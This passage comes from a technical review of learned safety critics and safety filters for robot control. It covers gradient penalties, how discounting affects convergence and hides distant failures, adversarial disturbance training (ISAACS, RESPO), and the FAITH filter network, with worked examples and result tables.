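2. pick random points on straight lines between safe and failed states, and penalise the harm function if its slope there differs from a small target;
3. penalise scores with the wrong sign, so that zero still marks the boundary of failure.

The second part is the gradient penalty. The method still uses the same yes-or-no labels, so nobody has to estimate how close an image is to failure.

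To fix the data mismatch, they let the task policy control about half of the training episodes and the safety actor the other half. Each episode starts from a recorded image and lasts only eight steps, because the world model's predictions get worse over time. The buffer also stores the next action from the policy in control. If the targets use this action, as the description suggests, the critic partly learns what happens when the task policy stays in control, and may rate task actions as more harmful than they would be if the safety actor took over.

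### Results in simulation and on a robot

In the simulated test, a car moving at constant speed had to steer around two circular obstacles. Over 100 unfiltered trajectories, the gradient penalty cut the largest one-step jump in the harm function from 1.2 to 0.17. Overall classification improved slightly and false alarms fell from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent, but the share of states that were failures but were labelled safe rose from 0.63 to 1.0 per cent.

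The next table shows how much each filter changed the steering when it intervened, on a range from −2 to 2, and how many of 100 trajectories avoided a collision. Without a filter, 41 per cent did.

| Harm function | Filter | Average change | Collision-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | Switching | 1.5 | 97% |
| Plain classifier | Closest acceptable action | 1.3 | 97% |
| With gradient penalty | Switching | 2.0 | 100% |
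| With gradient penalty | Closest acceptable action | 1.1 | 100% |

Nakamura and colleagues report 45 per cent smoother interventions, a drop from 2.0 to 1.1. The plain classifier's drop was 13 per cent. The drops differ partly because the gradient penalty made the switching filter more abrupt. LatentCBF's changes were 27 per cent smaller than those of the plain classifier's switching filter.

In a hardware test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. The researchers ran 60 trials per method, 20 from each of three starting positions. The table shows how many trials ended in a safe lift.

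| Filter | Start that leads to unsafe grasps | Start that leads to safe grasps | Start that leads to both | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 3 | 23 (38%) |
| Switching | 2 | 20 | 1 | 23 (38%) |
| LatentCBF without gradient penalty | 0 | 20 | 3 | 23 (38%) |
| LatentCBF | 20 | 20 | 8 | 48 (80%) |

All three filters prevented every spill, but the switching filter and the version without the gradient penalty did so by stalling in 62 per cent of trials. LatentCBF stalled in 20 per cent, all from the mixed start, where its corrections sometimes led the task policy into situations it had not learned to handle. Most of the improvement comes from a single starting position. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

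The researchers tested the mixed data separately by having the arm repeat a scripted unsafe lift. Without task data, the filter made erratic movements and the bag spilled in 20 per cent of trials. When task data was included, the arm slid the bag along the table instead of lifting it. The paper plots only ten trajectories per method, so this evidence is more limited.

The filter scores 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. Scoring that many brings back the selection effect, since some harmful actions near the proposed one may pass because of chance errors in the critic. LatentCBF uses a single critic, so only the allowance ε and the better training data protect it. A natural next experiment would combine mixed data with a second critic.

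### Comparing predicted and observed harm

A designer can find such errors by checking the critic against what actually happens, separately for each source of actions:

1. Freeze the critic and the actor, and choose test states, many of them close to the boundary between feasible and infeasible.
2. In each state, take one action from the safety actor, one from the task controller and one at random. Record the critic's score for each.
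3. Execute each action in a simulator, let the safety actor control every later step, and continue past any violation.
4. Compute the observed harm by working backwards from the end of the run. Start with G = h at the last state, and at each earlier one set G to (1−γ)h + γ max{h, G}.
5. Subtract the observed harm from the predicted harm. For each group, report the average, the spread and the share of actions that the critic accepted but that led to a violation.

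Step 4 uses the critic's own discounting so that discounting bias isn't mistaken for critic error. Step 5 should compute the share of violations from the undiscounted peak. If motion is partly random, each action needs several runs.

Fujimoto et al. and Gao et al. averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. This detects errors on the policy's own actions but provides little evidence about errors on another controller's actions. The average can also be near zero when large positive and negative errors cancel.

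| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm too low for actor actions, about right for random ones | The actor has found the critic's errors | Twin critics, an ensemble, more data from the actor |
| Right for actor actions, wrong for task actions | The buffer lacks task behaviour | Mixed data collection |
| Right for actor and task actions, wrong for random ones | Poor coverage of unusual actions | Nothing, unless a search or filter samples such actions |
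| Too low for all three | Missing dangerous states, or bias in the targets | More data near failure, more pessimistic targets |
| Too high for all three by a similar amount | Excess pessimism | Less pessimism, or a higher acceptance threshold |
| Nearly constant, then a sudden jump | A saturated failure classifier | A gradient penalty or a distance-based harm function |

If observed harm is high after all three kinds of action, the safety actor may be controlling the later steps badly. Rerunning some cases with a search in place of the actor will show whether a better response existed.

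When the harm function is a learned classifier, the observed harm should come from human labels or the simulator's record of failures. Otherwise a spill that the classifier misses will count as safe in both the prediction and the observation. The groups also need to be large enough to reveal rare errors. If none of 100 accepted task actions leads to a violation, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

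## Keeping actor and critic stable together

The critic's Bellman targets are computed from the actor's actions, so every actor update changes the scores the critic should learn. Every critic update also changes the gradient that the actor follows to lower those scores. Training the two networks together may therefore not converge, even if each would converge with the other held fixed.

A small model shows how this can cause oscillation. Suppose the true harm of an action a between −1 and 1 is ½a², which has slope a and is lowest at a = 0. The critic estimates this slope as m, and each update moves m a fraction β of the way towards the true slope at the actor's current action. At the same time, the actor changes its action by −αm.

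In one example, the actor learns faster than the critic, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, starting from a = −1 and m = 0. When the action reaches zero, m still reflects the steeper slope at earlier actions, so the action overshoots to about 0.6, then swings back to −0.4. Each swing takes about 100 updates. If the two rates are swapped, the action approaches zero without overshooting.

### Why discounting makes the equation converge

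If two candidate critics' scores differ by at most D for every state and action, their minima at any next state also differ by at most D. Taking the larger of each minimum and the same present harm h(s) cannot widen the gap, so the critics still differ by at most D after one undiscounted update. But the update is not a contraction, because the gap doesn't always shrink. In the earlier example, a critic that always outputs 100 satisfies the undiscounted equation, so updating never brings it closer to the true scores.

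If two critics differ by at most D, they differ by at most γD after one discounted update, because the term (1−γ)h(s) is the same for both and cancels, and γ multiplies everything else. After n updates they differ by at most γⁿD, which shrinks to zero, so there is only one solution and the updates converge to it from any initial critic.

The same argument works if a fixed actor chooses the next action, and Rao and colleagues prove it for any fixed policy. During joint training, each update still moves the critic towards a solution, but that solution changes whenever the actor does.

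### How the actor's shortfall accumulates

Suppose that at every next state, the actor's action scores at most ε above the critic's minimum. Let E be the largest amount by which the resulting critic exceeds the exact solution of the discounted equation. At any next state, the critic's minimum is at most E too high, and the actor's choice adds at most ε. Taking the maximum with h(s) cannot increase this error, and γ then multiplies it. Therefore

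E ≤ γ(E + ε), which gives E ≤ γε/(1−γ)

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.99. If h is in metres, an actor that misses the minimum by a centimetre at each decision can make the critic wrong by almost a metre.

Like a single missed minimum, the error can only overstate harm, so an otherwise exact critic classifies a smaller set of states as safe.

The limit is a worst case, reached only if the actor misses by the full ε at every step of a long path. If the worst moment is 20 steps ahead, only 20 misses count, and they add up to at most 0.18. The limit also grows with the discount factor, from 9ε at the γ = 0.9 used in CrossSafe to 199ε at the γ = 0.995 used in LatentCBF. The extra harm from sampling a random actor's actions accumulates in much the same way.

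### Failures that discounting hides

Discounting itself causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose h is −1 for k steps, after which a violation with h = 0.5 is unavoidable. The true peak harm is 0.5 from the start. One step before the violation, the discounted value is

(1−γ)(−1) + γ(0.5) = 1.5γ − 1

Each further step back multiplies the 1.5 by another γ, so k steps before the violation the value is

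V = 1.5γᵏ − 1

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.003 at 40 steps and −0.007 at 41. A failure that is certain but more than 40 steps away therefore looks safe, even with a perfectly trained critic and an actor with no shortfall. At 50 decisions per second, 40 steps take 0.8 seconds.

The table shows what γ controls. The last column uses the same example.

| γ | Updates to shrink a gap to 1% | Largest error from ε = 0.01 | Steps ahead at which the failure still looks unsafe |
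|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.99 | 40 |
| 0.995 | 919 | 1.99 | 80 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 9.99 | 405 |

The harm function's scale matters too. If h were −5 before the violation instead of −1, states more than 9 steps before the violation would look safe at γ = 0.99. A robot in open space can therefore get a later warning than one that is already close to an obstacle. Raising all values of h below −0.1 to −0.1 would extend the 9 steps to 178, but it would also make h flat over most safe states, the fault that Nakamura and colleagues found in failure classifiers.

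Akametalu and colleagues' earlier discounting method has a similar weakness. Solanki and colleagues point out that it gives less weight to later unsafe events, so its safe set matches the true one only when there is no discounting, and then the contraction is lost too.

The direction of the error changes when the system must reach a target as well as avoid failure. Hsu and colleagues showed that the discounted equation then accepts only states from which the system can succeed, and that the accepted set approaches the full set of such states as γ approaches 1. Discounting treats every step as a possible end of the episode, and an episode that ends before the system reaches its target counts as a failure.

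### Raising the discount factor during training

One compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it in stages. The critic first learns to predict imminent danger, where it converges quickly and the actor's errors accumulate little, and then learns to predict danger further ahead. Starting at γ = 0.9 and halving 1−γ at each stage gives 0.95, 0.975 and 0.9875, which lengthens the warning in the example above from 3 steps to 7, 16 and 32.

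Each increase in γ also changes the correct scores. At 32 steps before the violation, the correct value rises from −0.33 to just above zero when γ goes from 0.975 to 0.9875. The critic has to relearn the values of such states, and the actor has to adapt to the new scores. Later stages are also harder to keep stable, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies both the convergence time and the largest accumulated error by about ten. It is therefore safer to raise γ only once the critic's scores on a fixed set of test states have stopped changing, and to return to the previous value if they start to oscillate.

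The final γ should depend on how early the system has to react. If a vehicle needs two seconds to stop and makes 50 decisions per second, the critic has to predict a failure 100 steps ahead. In the example, this requires a γ of at least 0.996.

### Learning from the undiscounted equation

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, leave out discounting altogether. They object that it makes critics less accurate and forces designers to use conservative thresholds. Their critic b(s,a) is 1 if failure can no longer be avoided after action a and 0 otherwise. With i(s) = 1 for a failure state and 0 for any other, it satisfies

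b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min over a′ of b(s′,a′)

This equation has several solutions, one of which labels every state and action unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that in any other solution, the system can stay forever in the region labelled safe, and no state outside that region can reach it. Suppose a robot can stay safe in either of two rooms with no passage between them. Labelling the first room safe and the second unsafe satisfies the equation. If a safe passage led from the second room to the first, the second would have to be labelled safe too.

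A similar result holds for peak harm. Suppose V satisfies the undiscounted equation V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}, and the system always takes the action that leads to the lowest V. Then V never rises along the path and is never below h, so the starting V is at least as high as every h on the path. A false solution can therefore only overstate the peak harm. The discounted solution is never above the true value, which therefore lies between the two.

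To avoid the solution that labels everything unsafe, Castellano and colleagues start from states and actions that they already know to be safe:

1. Train a classifier on the known safe data.
2. Run the system, choosing at random among the actions that the classifier labels safe, and store the transitions.
3. Compute a new label for each transition from the right-hand side of the equation, and add those with a label of at least ½ to the unsafe data.
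4. Train the classifier until it reproduces every label.
5. Recompute the labels with the new classifier, and retrain until they no longer change.

In preliminary tests on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, the method did better than the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues. But it assumes deterministic motion and a small set of possible actions, so it computes the minimum exactly and uses no actor. If an actor missed a safe action, the critic could label a state unsafe when it is safe. Without discounting, this error would spread undiminished to every earlier state whose only safe route passes through the mislabelled one.

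### A discounted cost that keeps its sign

Solanki and colleagues (2026) keep the discounting but replace the peak with a total. In their paper, the system tries to reach a target set. For avoidance, the signs are flipped, so the cost is positive inside the unsafe set and zero elsewhere, and the safety value is the lowest discounted total cost the system can achieve. Since every discount weight is positive, this value is zero if the system can stay out of the unsafe set and positive if it cannot. They also prove that the one-step update is a contraction and that its solution approaches the exact continuous-time solution as the time step shrinks.

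In the earlier example, with a cost of 0.5 at the violation, the value k steps before it is 0.5γᵏ. This is positive at any distance, so a state that leads to the violation never scores as safe. But with γ = 0.99 and k = 400, the value is only 0.009, and a small error in the network can make the state look safe. All safe states also score the same, as with on-off failure labels, so the critic gives no safety margin for these states and no slope for the actor to follow. Solanki and colleagues compared learned values with a numerical solution on one classical benchmark, which is too little evidence to tell how often network errors would make a distant failure look safe on a large robot.

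### Target networks and slower actors

Peak harm always lies between the smallest and largest possible values of h, so critic scores outside this range are a clear sign that training has become unstable.

A network can produce such scores because it uses the same weights for many states. Suppose a critic with a single weight w gives a state the score w and the next state the score 2w. Let h = −1, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.5. The target for the first state is −0.01 + 0.99 × 2w = 0.98, so training raises w. This also raises the next state's score, which raises the target. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to its target, w reaches about 1.3 after ten updates and passes 5,000 after 100. Fitting the network in this way makes the scores diverge even though the equation is a contraction.

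A target network slows this feedback because the target changes only gradually, but it doesn't remove the cause, so w would still grow in this example. Limiting the targets to the range of h stops the growth, though it can leave the score stuck too high. Training on the next state as well corrects the error, because that state's own harm then lowers w.

Slower target networks also delay the spread of danger estimates to earlier states. If the target network moves 0.005 of the way towards the critic's weights at each update, it lags about 200 updates behind. Spreading an estimate back 40 steps, one step at a time, would then take about 8,000 updates. If the scores are steady but the critic predicts danger only just before it occurs, the target network may be too slow, or γ too low.

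When an actor learns too fast, its action in the same test state usually keeps swinging, as in the slope example. The designer can lower the actor's learning rate or update the actor less often. TD3, for example, updates its actor once for every two critic updates.

Slowing the actor may make matters worse if the region that the critic labels safe keeps shrinking while the actor's actions hardly change. The likely cause is that the actor is missing the lowest-scoring actions and the resulting errors are building up in the critic. Searching over actions in a few of the newly rejected states can check this. If the search finds actions with much lower scores than the actor's, the actor needs more updates or a better way out of local minima, and a lower γ will limit the build-up of errors in the meantime.

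### RESPO and two-timescale proofs

Proofs that actor-critic methods converge usually assume that their parts learn at very different speeds. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, it can settle on nearly correct scores before the actor changes noticeably.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a result for RESPO, a method that trains one policy to earn reward and avoid harm. From fastest to slowest, its parts are

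1. two critics, one for the sum of future rewards, R(s), and one for the sum of future costs, C(s);
2. the policy;
3. an estimate p(s) of the probability that a violation will follow from state s;
4. a multiplier λ, which sets how much costs count against reward.

The policy minimises the average of

(1 − p(s)) × (−R(s) + λC(s)) + p(s) × C(s)

The policy pursues reward where a violation is unlikely, and λ grows if costs still occur. Where a violation is almost certain, the policy ignores reward and limits the damage.

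Ganai and colleagues use a sum of costs because a peak can be a weak guide once a violation is unavoidable. Preventing smaller violations before or after the worst one does not lower the peak, so a policy that minimises the peak could in principle cause any number of them. When they replaced the sum with a peak in RESPO's framework, costs were much higher. This is a good reason to add a sum of costs in infeasible states, though a sum does not measure how narrowly a safe path avoids failure.

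The proof sets three conditions on the learning rates. Each rate must sum to infinity over all updates, so that learning can go as far as it needs to. The squares of each rate must have a finite sum, so that random errors average out. Each slower rate must also become negligible compared with the next faster one. For update k, the rates 1/k^0.6, 1/k^0.7, 1/k^0.8 and 1/k^0.9 satisfy all three conditions. But these rates separate slowly. After 10,000 updates, each is only about 2.5 times the next, and after a million, about 4 times.

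The proof also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that a single policy can incur no cost from every starting state where this is possible. The critics, the policy and the estimate p must be smooth functions of their weights. Under these conditions, the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum, which can be far from the safest policy.

Training deep networks for robots breaks several of these conditions. Robots have continuous states and actions, most training uses learning rates that never fall to zero, and ReLU networks aren't smooth everywhere. The proof also relies on the critics settling on correct scores while the policy is nearly fixed, but the one-weight example shows that a critic trained on too few states may not settle at all.

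The order of the learning speeds still seems to matter in practice. On two simulated navigation tasks, Ganai and colleagues made the learning rate of p 10 or 100 times higher or lower. Reward fell either way, and the policy became too cautious. They explain that if p learns too fast, it describes the failures of the current policy instead of those of the safest one. If p learns too slowly, λ becomes very large before p is accurate.

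With the intended rates, RESPO usually earned the most reward of the safety methods tested and kept costs low. On a simulated running cheetah it did so without any violations. On a task with buttons and moving obstacles, a method based on peak harm earned slightly more reward, but with over three times as many violations.

### Training against an adversary

A safety actor trained in a simulator may fail on a real robot because of wind, uneven ground or errors in the simulated physics. One remedy is to train a second actor, the disturbance, to cause as much harm as possible within set limits. The critic scores a state together with both actions. The safety actor learns to lower this score, while the disturbance actor learns to raise it.

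Two actors that learn at the same speed can circle a solution without settling on it. Suppose harm is a × d, where the control actor chooses a to minimise harm and the disturbance actor chooses d to maximise it, both between −1 and 1. The safest control action is a = 0, because no disturbance can then cause harm. But if both actors follow the gradient with a step size of 0.1, they circle the point a = d = 0. Each loop takes about 63 updates and is 37 per cent wider than the last, until the actions reach their limits. If the disturbance actor instead finds the worst disturbance before every control update, the control actor has a fixed objective, to minimise |a|, and ends within 0.1 of zero.

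Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, use this idea in a method with three networks: a critic, a control actor and a disturbance actor. They first train the control actor without disturbances and then a disturbance actor against it. Joint training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a disturbance policy from a leaderboard of the strongest past ones, favouring those that win most often.
2. Run an episode with the current control actor against it. Store each state, both actions, the next state and the harm there.
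3. Update the critic, then update the current disturbance actor to raise the critic's score.
4. After several such updates, update the control actor once to lower the score.
5. Periodically add the current control and disturbance actors to their leaderboards, play all the pairings and drop the weakest actors.

With the signs flipped, the critic's target is

y = (1−γ) h(s′) + γ max{ h(s′), Q̄(s′,a′,d′) }

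where a′ and d′ come from the current actors. Both actors are random, as in SAC, and their entropy terms shrink during training. Updating the control actor less often lets the disturbance adapt to it, as in the second version of the a × d example. The leaderboard stops the control actor from specialising against one opponent. If it moves to a = −1 to counter d = 1, an older policy that plays d = −1 will win more often, appear in more episodes and push it back.

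The test system was a small simulated car on a road with obstacles. Its state had only five variables, so the researchers could also compute the solution on a grid with 91 million points. The learned critic had less than a thousandth as many parameters as the grid had points. Its false-safe rate was 1.4 per cent and its false-unsafe rate 20.4 per cent. The control actor failed against the worst disturbance in 10.4 per cent of the states where the grid solution stayed safe.

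Control actors trained without disturbances or with random ones quickly became less safe as the disturbances became stronger. Random disturbances rarely include the worst case, so they prepare an actor for average conditions. The ISAACS actor trained against the strongest disturbances came close to the grid solution.

With the extra actor, the critic's scores can be too low as well as too high. As before, a control actor that misses its best action by up to ε can raise the scores by as much as γε/(1−γ). A disturbance actor that misses the worst-case disturbance by up to δ can lower them by as much as γδ/(1−γ), which can make unsafe states look safe.

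Hsu and colleagues found that in 12 per cent of the states where the control actor fails against the worst disturbance, a simulation with the learned disturbance predicted that it would stay safe. They also compared three ways of deciding when the safety actor should take over. Using the sign of the critic's score kept 94 per cent of runs safe, and simulating the learned disturbance kept 99 per cent safe. Checking all permitted disturbances over the next 50 steps prevented every violation but led to more frequent interventions.

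### Convergence claims for adversarial training

ISAACS has no proof that its three networks converge. Rao and colleagues prove convergence for a related method with a single policy for both reward and safety. In their method, a safety critic estimates the peak harm of the current policy and learns quickly. A second value function, which combines reward and safety, learns slowly and determines the policy. The disturbance is chosen after the control action and can depend on it.

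The main difficulty is that a tiny change in the slow value function can switch the policy to a completely different action, which makes the safety critic's correct scores jump. Standard two-timescale proofs assume that these scores change smoothly. Rao and colleagues therefore let the safety critic follow a set of possible scores when several actions tie. They prove that once the value function is close enough to one with a safe policy, it moves closer still, and the policy's reward then converges to the highest it can earn while staying safe. But they don't prove that training will get that close.

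The proof covers finite tables, and its main version updates every entry at each step. The proof also requires scaling up the safety margin so that safety never limits the reward of a safe policy. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step and a smallest margin of 0.1, the scale factor is about 1,000. The researchers warn that factors this large can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they tune the factor by hand.

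Their neural version, JointSAC, closely follows ISAACS and trains its control and disturbance actors at different speeds. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks with an adversarial disturbance, using five training seeds and 300 test runs per seed. JointSAC's average cost per episode never exceeded 0.03. On the standard hopper, it earned a return of 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a safety filter that switches to a separate safety actor near the boundary. The filter had no violations on that task, while JointSAC's average cost was 0.03. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lasting safety no longer holds once neural networks replace the tables.

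## Using the actor and critic in a safety filter, and testing the result

After training, the safety actor is usually part of a safety filter. A task controller proposes an action a₀ in each state, and the filter needs a rule for accepting a₀ and a way to replace it if it is rejected.

### Switching to the actor's action

The simplest filter executes the proposal if

Q(s,a₀) ≤ −δ

and otherwise executes the actor's action, μ(s). The margin δ is zero or more and allows for errors in the critic. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a rule of this kind in which the user sets the margin, while CrossSafe uses a margin of zero.

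If the critic were exact and the actor always found the minimum, this filter would keep the system safe forever, starting from any feasible state. An accepted action has a true score of zero or below, so it leads to another feasible state. If the filter rejects the proposal, it uses the actor's action, which also scores zero or below because the current state is feasible. The next state is therefore feasible too.

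Once the filter rejects a proposal, the outcome depends on the actor's replacement. In CrossSafe, the actor took over in about 13 per cent of control steps on the robots used in training. On Piper, a robot that Tabbara and colleagues left out of training, the filter raised the collision rate from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent, so the replacements can be worse than the proposals.

Switching can also make the motion jerky. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, point out that a switching filter is in principle the least restrictive kind, since it intervenes only when the system reaches the boundary of the safe set. But if the task controller keeps driving the system towards that boundary, control can jump back and forth between the task controller and the safety controller. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026)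 raises the same objection for a robot hand, and instead changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

### Finding the nearest acceptable action

A projection filter looks for the acceptable action closest to the proposal:

minimise |a − a₀|² over all permitted a, subject to Q(s,a) ≤ −δ

For the cart five metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second with one decision per second, the exact score is 2.5 + 3.5a + 0.5a². Suppose the task controller proposes coasting and δ is 0.2 metres. A switching filter brakes fully, while a projection filter applies 88 per cent of full braking, which leaves exactly the required margin.

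Finding the acceptable action nearest the proposal is a new constrained minimisation, and it is as hard as finding the critic's minimum. A program that always found this action, or reported that none exists, could also find the minimum by bisection, lowering the threshold when some action passes and raising it when none does. Fourteen calls to the program would locate the minimum to within 0.001 if the scores span a range of 10. The actor doesn't solve this problem, because its action may be acceptable but far from the proposal.

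The projection is easy to compute when the safety condition is linear in the action, as in the linear filters described earlier. Wang and colleagues note that in discrete time the condition applies to the next state, and the projection problem is generally nonconvex.

The language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues approximates the projection by sampling. For a block-stacking task it uses 200 candidates, half from the safety actor and half noisy copies of the proposal, and falls back on the actor's mean action if none passes. As the number of action dimensions grows, the noisy copies change the proposal more than necessary. If a critic is linear in a 29-dimensional action and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, the best of 100 copies moves about 0.25 in the direction that reduces harm. It also moves at random in the other 28 directions, so it ends up about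 0.59 from the proposal, while an exact projection would achieve the same reduction with a change of 0.25.

Sometimes the projection has no solution. With δ = 0.6, the cart has no acceptable action, because even full braking scores only −0.5. If the critic is correct, an infeasible state has no acceptable action for any margin δ ≥ 0. The projection then doesn't specify which action to take, although the choice still determines how bad the violation will be.

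### FAITH: a network that corrects the proposal

FAITH, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on the 29-joint humanoid, trains a network to do the projection. Its four parts are a safety critic, a backup actor, a filter network and a task policy. The critic and backup actor train with the loop described earlier, in which the backup actor supplies the minimum for the Bellman targets. On the humanoid, the researchers also penalise backup actions that differ from those in the replay buffer, because the critic is less reliable on unfamiliar actions.

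The filter network takes the state and the proposal, and outputs a correction Δ:

F(s,a₀) = a₀ + Δ(s,a₀), clipped to the permitted range

Training minimises the average of

|F(s,a₀) − a₀|² + λ max{ 0, Q(s,F(s,a₀)) + δ }

The first term keeps the correction small. The second term is zero when the action is acceptable and otherwise grows with the predicted violation. The states come from the replay buffer, and the proposals are a mixture of stored and random actions. The correction starts near zero, and λ rises during training so that safety gradually takes priority.

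If the critic is linear, the filter reaches the limit only if λ ≥ 2v/g², where v is the amount by which the proposal's score exceeds the limit and g is the critic's slope. Moving the action a distance x in the best direction gives a loss of x² + λ(v − gx), which is lowest at x = λg/2, and the filter has to move v/g to reach the limit. With v = 0.6 and g = 0.5, λ must be at least 4.8, and at 2.4 the filter stops halfway to the limit. Faster control requires a larger λ because each action changes the score less. At 50 decisions per second, the cart's critic has a slope of about 0.06, so λ must be at least 33 for the filter to change a proposal to coast into full braking.

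The task policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with the filter in place and no safety term in its reward. It therefore learns which of its proposed actions the filter will change, and can plan around the corrections. Zhang and colleagues show that, with a perfect filter, the best task policy earns as much reward as the best policy that obeys the safety constraint. A perfect filter never lets the system leave the feasible set and never changes an action that would keep it there.

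During training, the backup actor also controls some trajectories, which gives the critic data on cautious behaviour. After training, the system needs only the task policy and the filter network.

### How close the filter comes to the least harm

The same loss tells the filter what to do when no action is acceptable. The penalty is then positive for every action, so the loss becomes

|a − a₀|² + λ(Q(s,a) + δ)

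Let a_λ be the action that minimises this loss, and a_Q the action with the lowest critic score. The loss at a_λ cannot exceed the loss at a_Q:

|a_λ − a₀|² + λQ(s,a_λ) ≤ |a_Q − a₀|² + λQ(s,a_Q)

Rearranging gives

λ( Q(s,a_λ) − Q(s,a_Q) ) ≤ |a_Q − a₀|² − |a_λ − a₀|² ≤ |a_Q − a₀|²

No two permitted actions are further apart than the diameter of the action range, written diam, so

Q(s,a_λ) − Q(s,a_Q) ≤ diam²/λ

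For an action with 29 dimensions, each between −1 and 1, the squared diameter of the action box is 29 × 2² = 116, so the ideal filter comes within 116/λ of the least predicted harm. Setting λ = 11,600 guarantees a gap of at most 0.01. The gap is usually smaller, because the proposed action and the best action are rarely in opposite corners of the box.

A similar comparison applies in states where some action is acceptable. That action's loss is just its squared distance from the proposed action, which is at most diam², so the ideal filter's score exceeds the limit −δ by at most diam²/λ. Setting the margin δ to diam²/λ therefore keeps that score at or below zero.

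The proof assumes a closed and bounded action range, a continuous critic, and a filter that minimises the loss globally for each state and proposal. A neural critic on a box meets the first two assumptions, but a trained filter network breaks the third because, like an actor, it can settle in a local minimum or fail to fit every state. The bound also compares scores from the learned critic, so it does not limit how far those scores are from the true harm.

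### FAITH's results on small systems

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with four types of baseline. RCRL adjusts the weight on harm while the policy learns. RC-CRPO alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that reduce harm. A version of PPO subtracts a fixed multiple of any positive harm from the reward. ROCBF corrects actions using a simplified model of the robot's motion.

The first test was the double integrator, the point with bounded acceleration that must stay between −1 and 1. The reward was highest at −2 and 2, so the task policy could always get more reward by leaving the safe region. From feasible starts, FAITH stayed safe in every episode and had the highest return of the methods that did so. From the 350 infeasible starts, it tied with PPO at a penalty weight of 100 for the lowest peak harm. Its return of −220.6 was within 1 per cent of the exact optimal controller's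 −219.4.

One task in Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks, rewards a car for driving in a circle while staying within boundaries. On this task, FAITH was again safe in every test episode, while every baseline had violations. The next table shows how changing parts of the method affected the results, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Double integrator, safe | Return | Car, safe | Return |
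|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 |
| New task policy with the finished filter | 99.98% | −221.1 | 100% | 18.5 |
| Task policy trained without the filter's effects | 97.52% | −230.5 | 98.44% | 9.0 |
| No data from the backup actor | 83.87% | −221.6 | 97.66% | 18.2 |
| Search over 1,025 actions instead of the filter network | 100% | −220.7 | 96.88% | 18.8 |
| Final λ at a quarter | 0.01% | −208.2 | 95.31% | 19.0 |
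| Final λ at half | 99.99% | −220.5 | 99.48% | 18.5 |
| Final λ doubled | 100% | −221.4 | 100% | 17.9 |

The linear example predicts the collapse at a quarter of the final λ, because a filter whose λ is too small stops short of the limit in state after state. Doubling λ reduced the return only slightly, so it is better to set λ too high than too low.

Without data from the backup actor, the double integrator's safety rate had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, which would fit two perfect runs and one with a safety rate of about 52 per cent. A designer who trained only once could easily miss this weakness.

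The search took 18 times as long as the filter network and made the car less safe. The search picks an action that only just passes the check, which leaves no margin if the critic is slightly wrong. The task policy had also learned to work with the network's corrections rather than the search's. Poor coverage is an unlikely cause, because 1,025 samples densely cover the car's two action dimensions.

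### FAITH on a humanoid

On the humanoid, only entering a protected region counts as unsafe, so falling over doesn't count. In the walking task, the robot starts at rest outside the regions and follows velocity commands. The push task adds a push at the start. ROCBF treats the robot's base as a point that can move at any commanded velocity. The number in brackets is a gain that controls how quickly the robot may approach a region. Each method ran for 4,096 episodes per task.

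| Method | Walking, safe | Return | Push, safe | Return | Peak harm in shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| ROCBF (0) | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| ROCBF (0.1) | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 |
| ROCBF (1) | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| ROCBF (5) | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

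FAITH's clearest advantage on the humanoid was in the walking task, where it kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return at a safety rate of 99.95 per cent, with two unsafe episodes. The two ROCBF versions with the same safety rate kept 86 and 90 per cent.

The push results are closer. FAITH was safe in 38 more episodes than the best ROCBF version, a difference of 0.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.8 if the episodes are independent. Its return was about 30 per cent lower, because it gives up balance to stay clear of the region. In the last column, which covers only starts from which every method failed, FAITH had the lowest average harm, but harm varied widely between episodes. The paper reports spreads between episodes, so they don't show how much the humanoid results would change if the networks were retrained.

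Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes marking the protected region. The robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a stronger one. These demonstrations show that the controller runs on real hardware, but they do not measure a safety rate, the amount of harm, or the effects of sensor noise or delays. The laser scanner updates only ten times a second, so the controller makes five decisions from each scan. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres between scans. All the experiments used only flat protected regions with vertical sides, and none modelled how badly an impact would injure a person.

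### A filter with a formula instead of a network

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) calculate the correction with a formula. They train five critics on recorded falls to predict whether a walking robot will stay up for the next H steps. The filter averages the five predictions, giving more weight to the most pessimistic ones.

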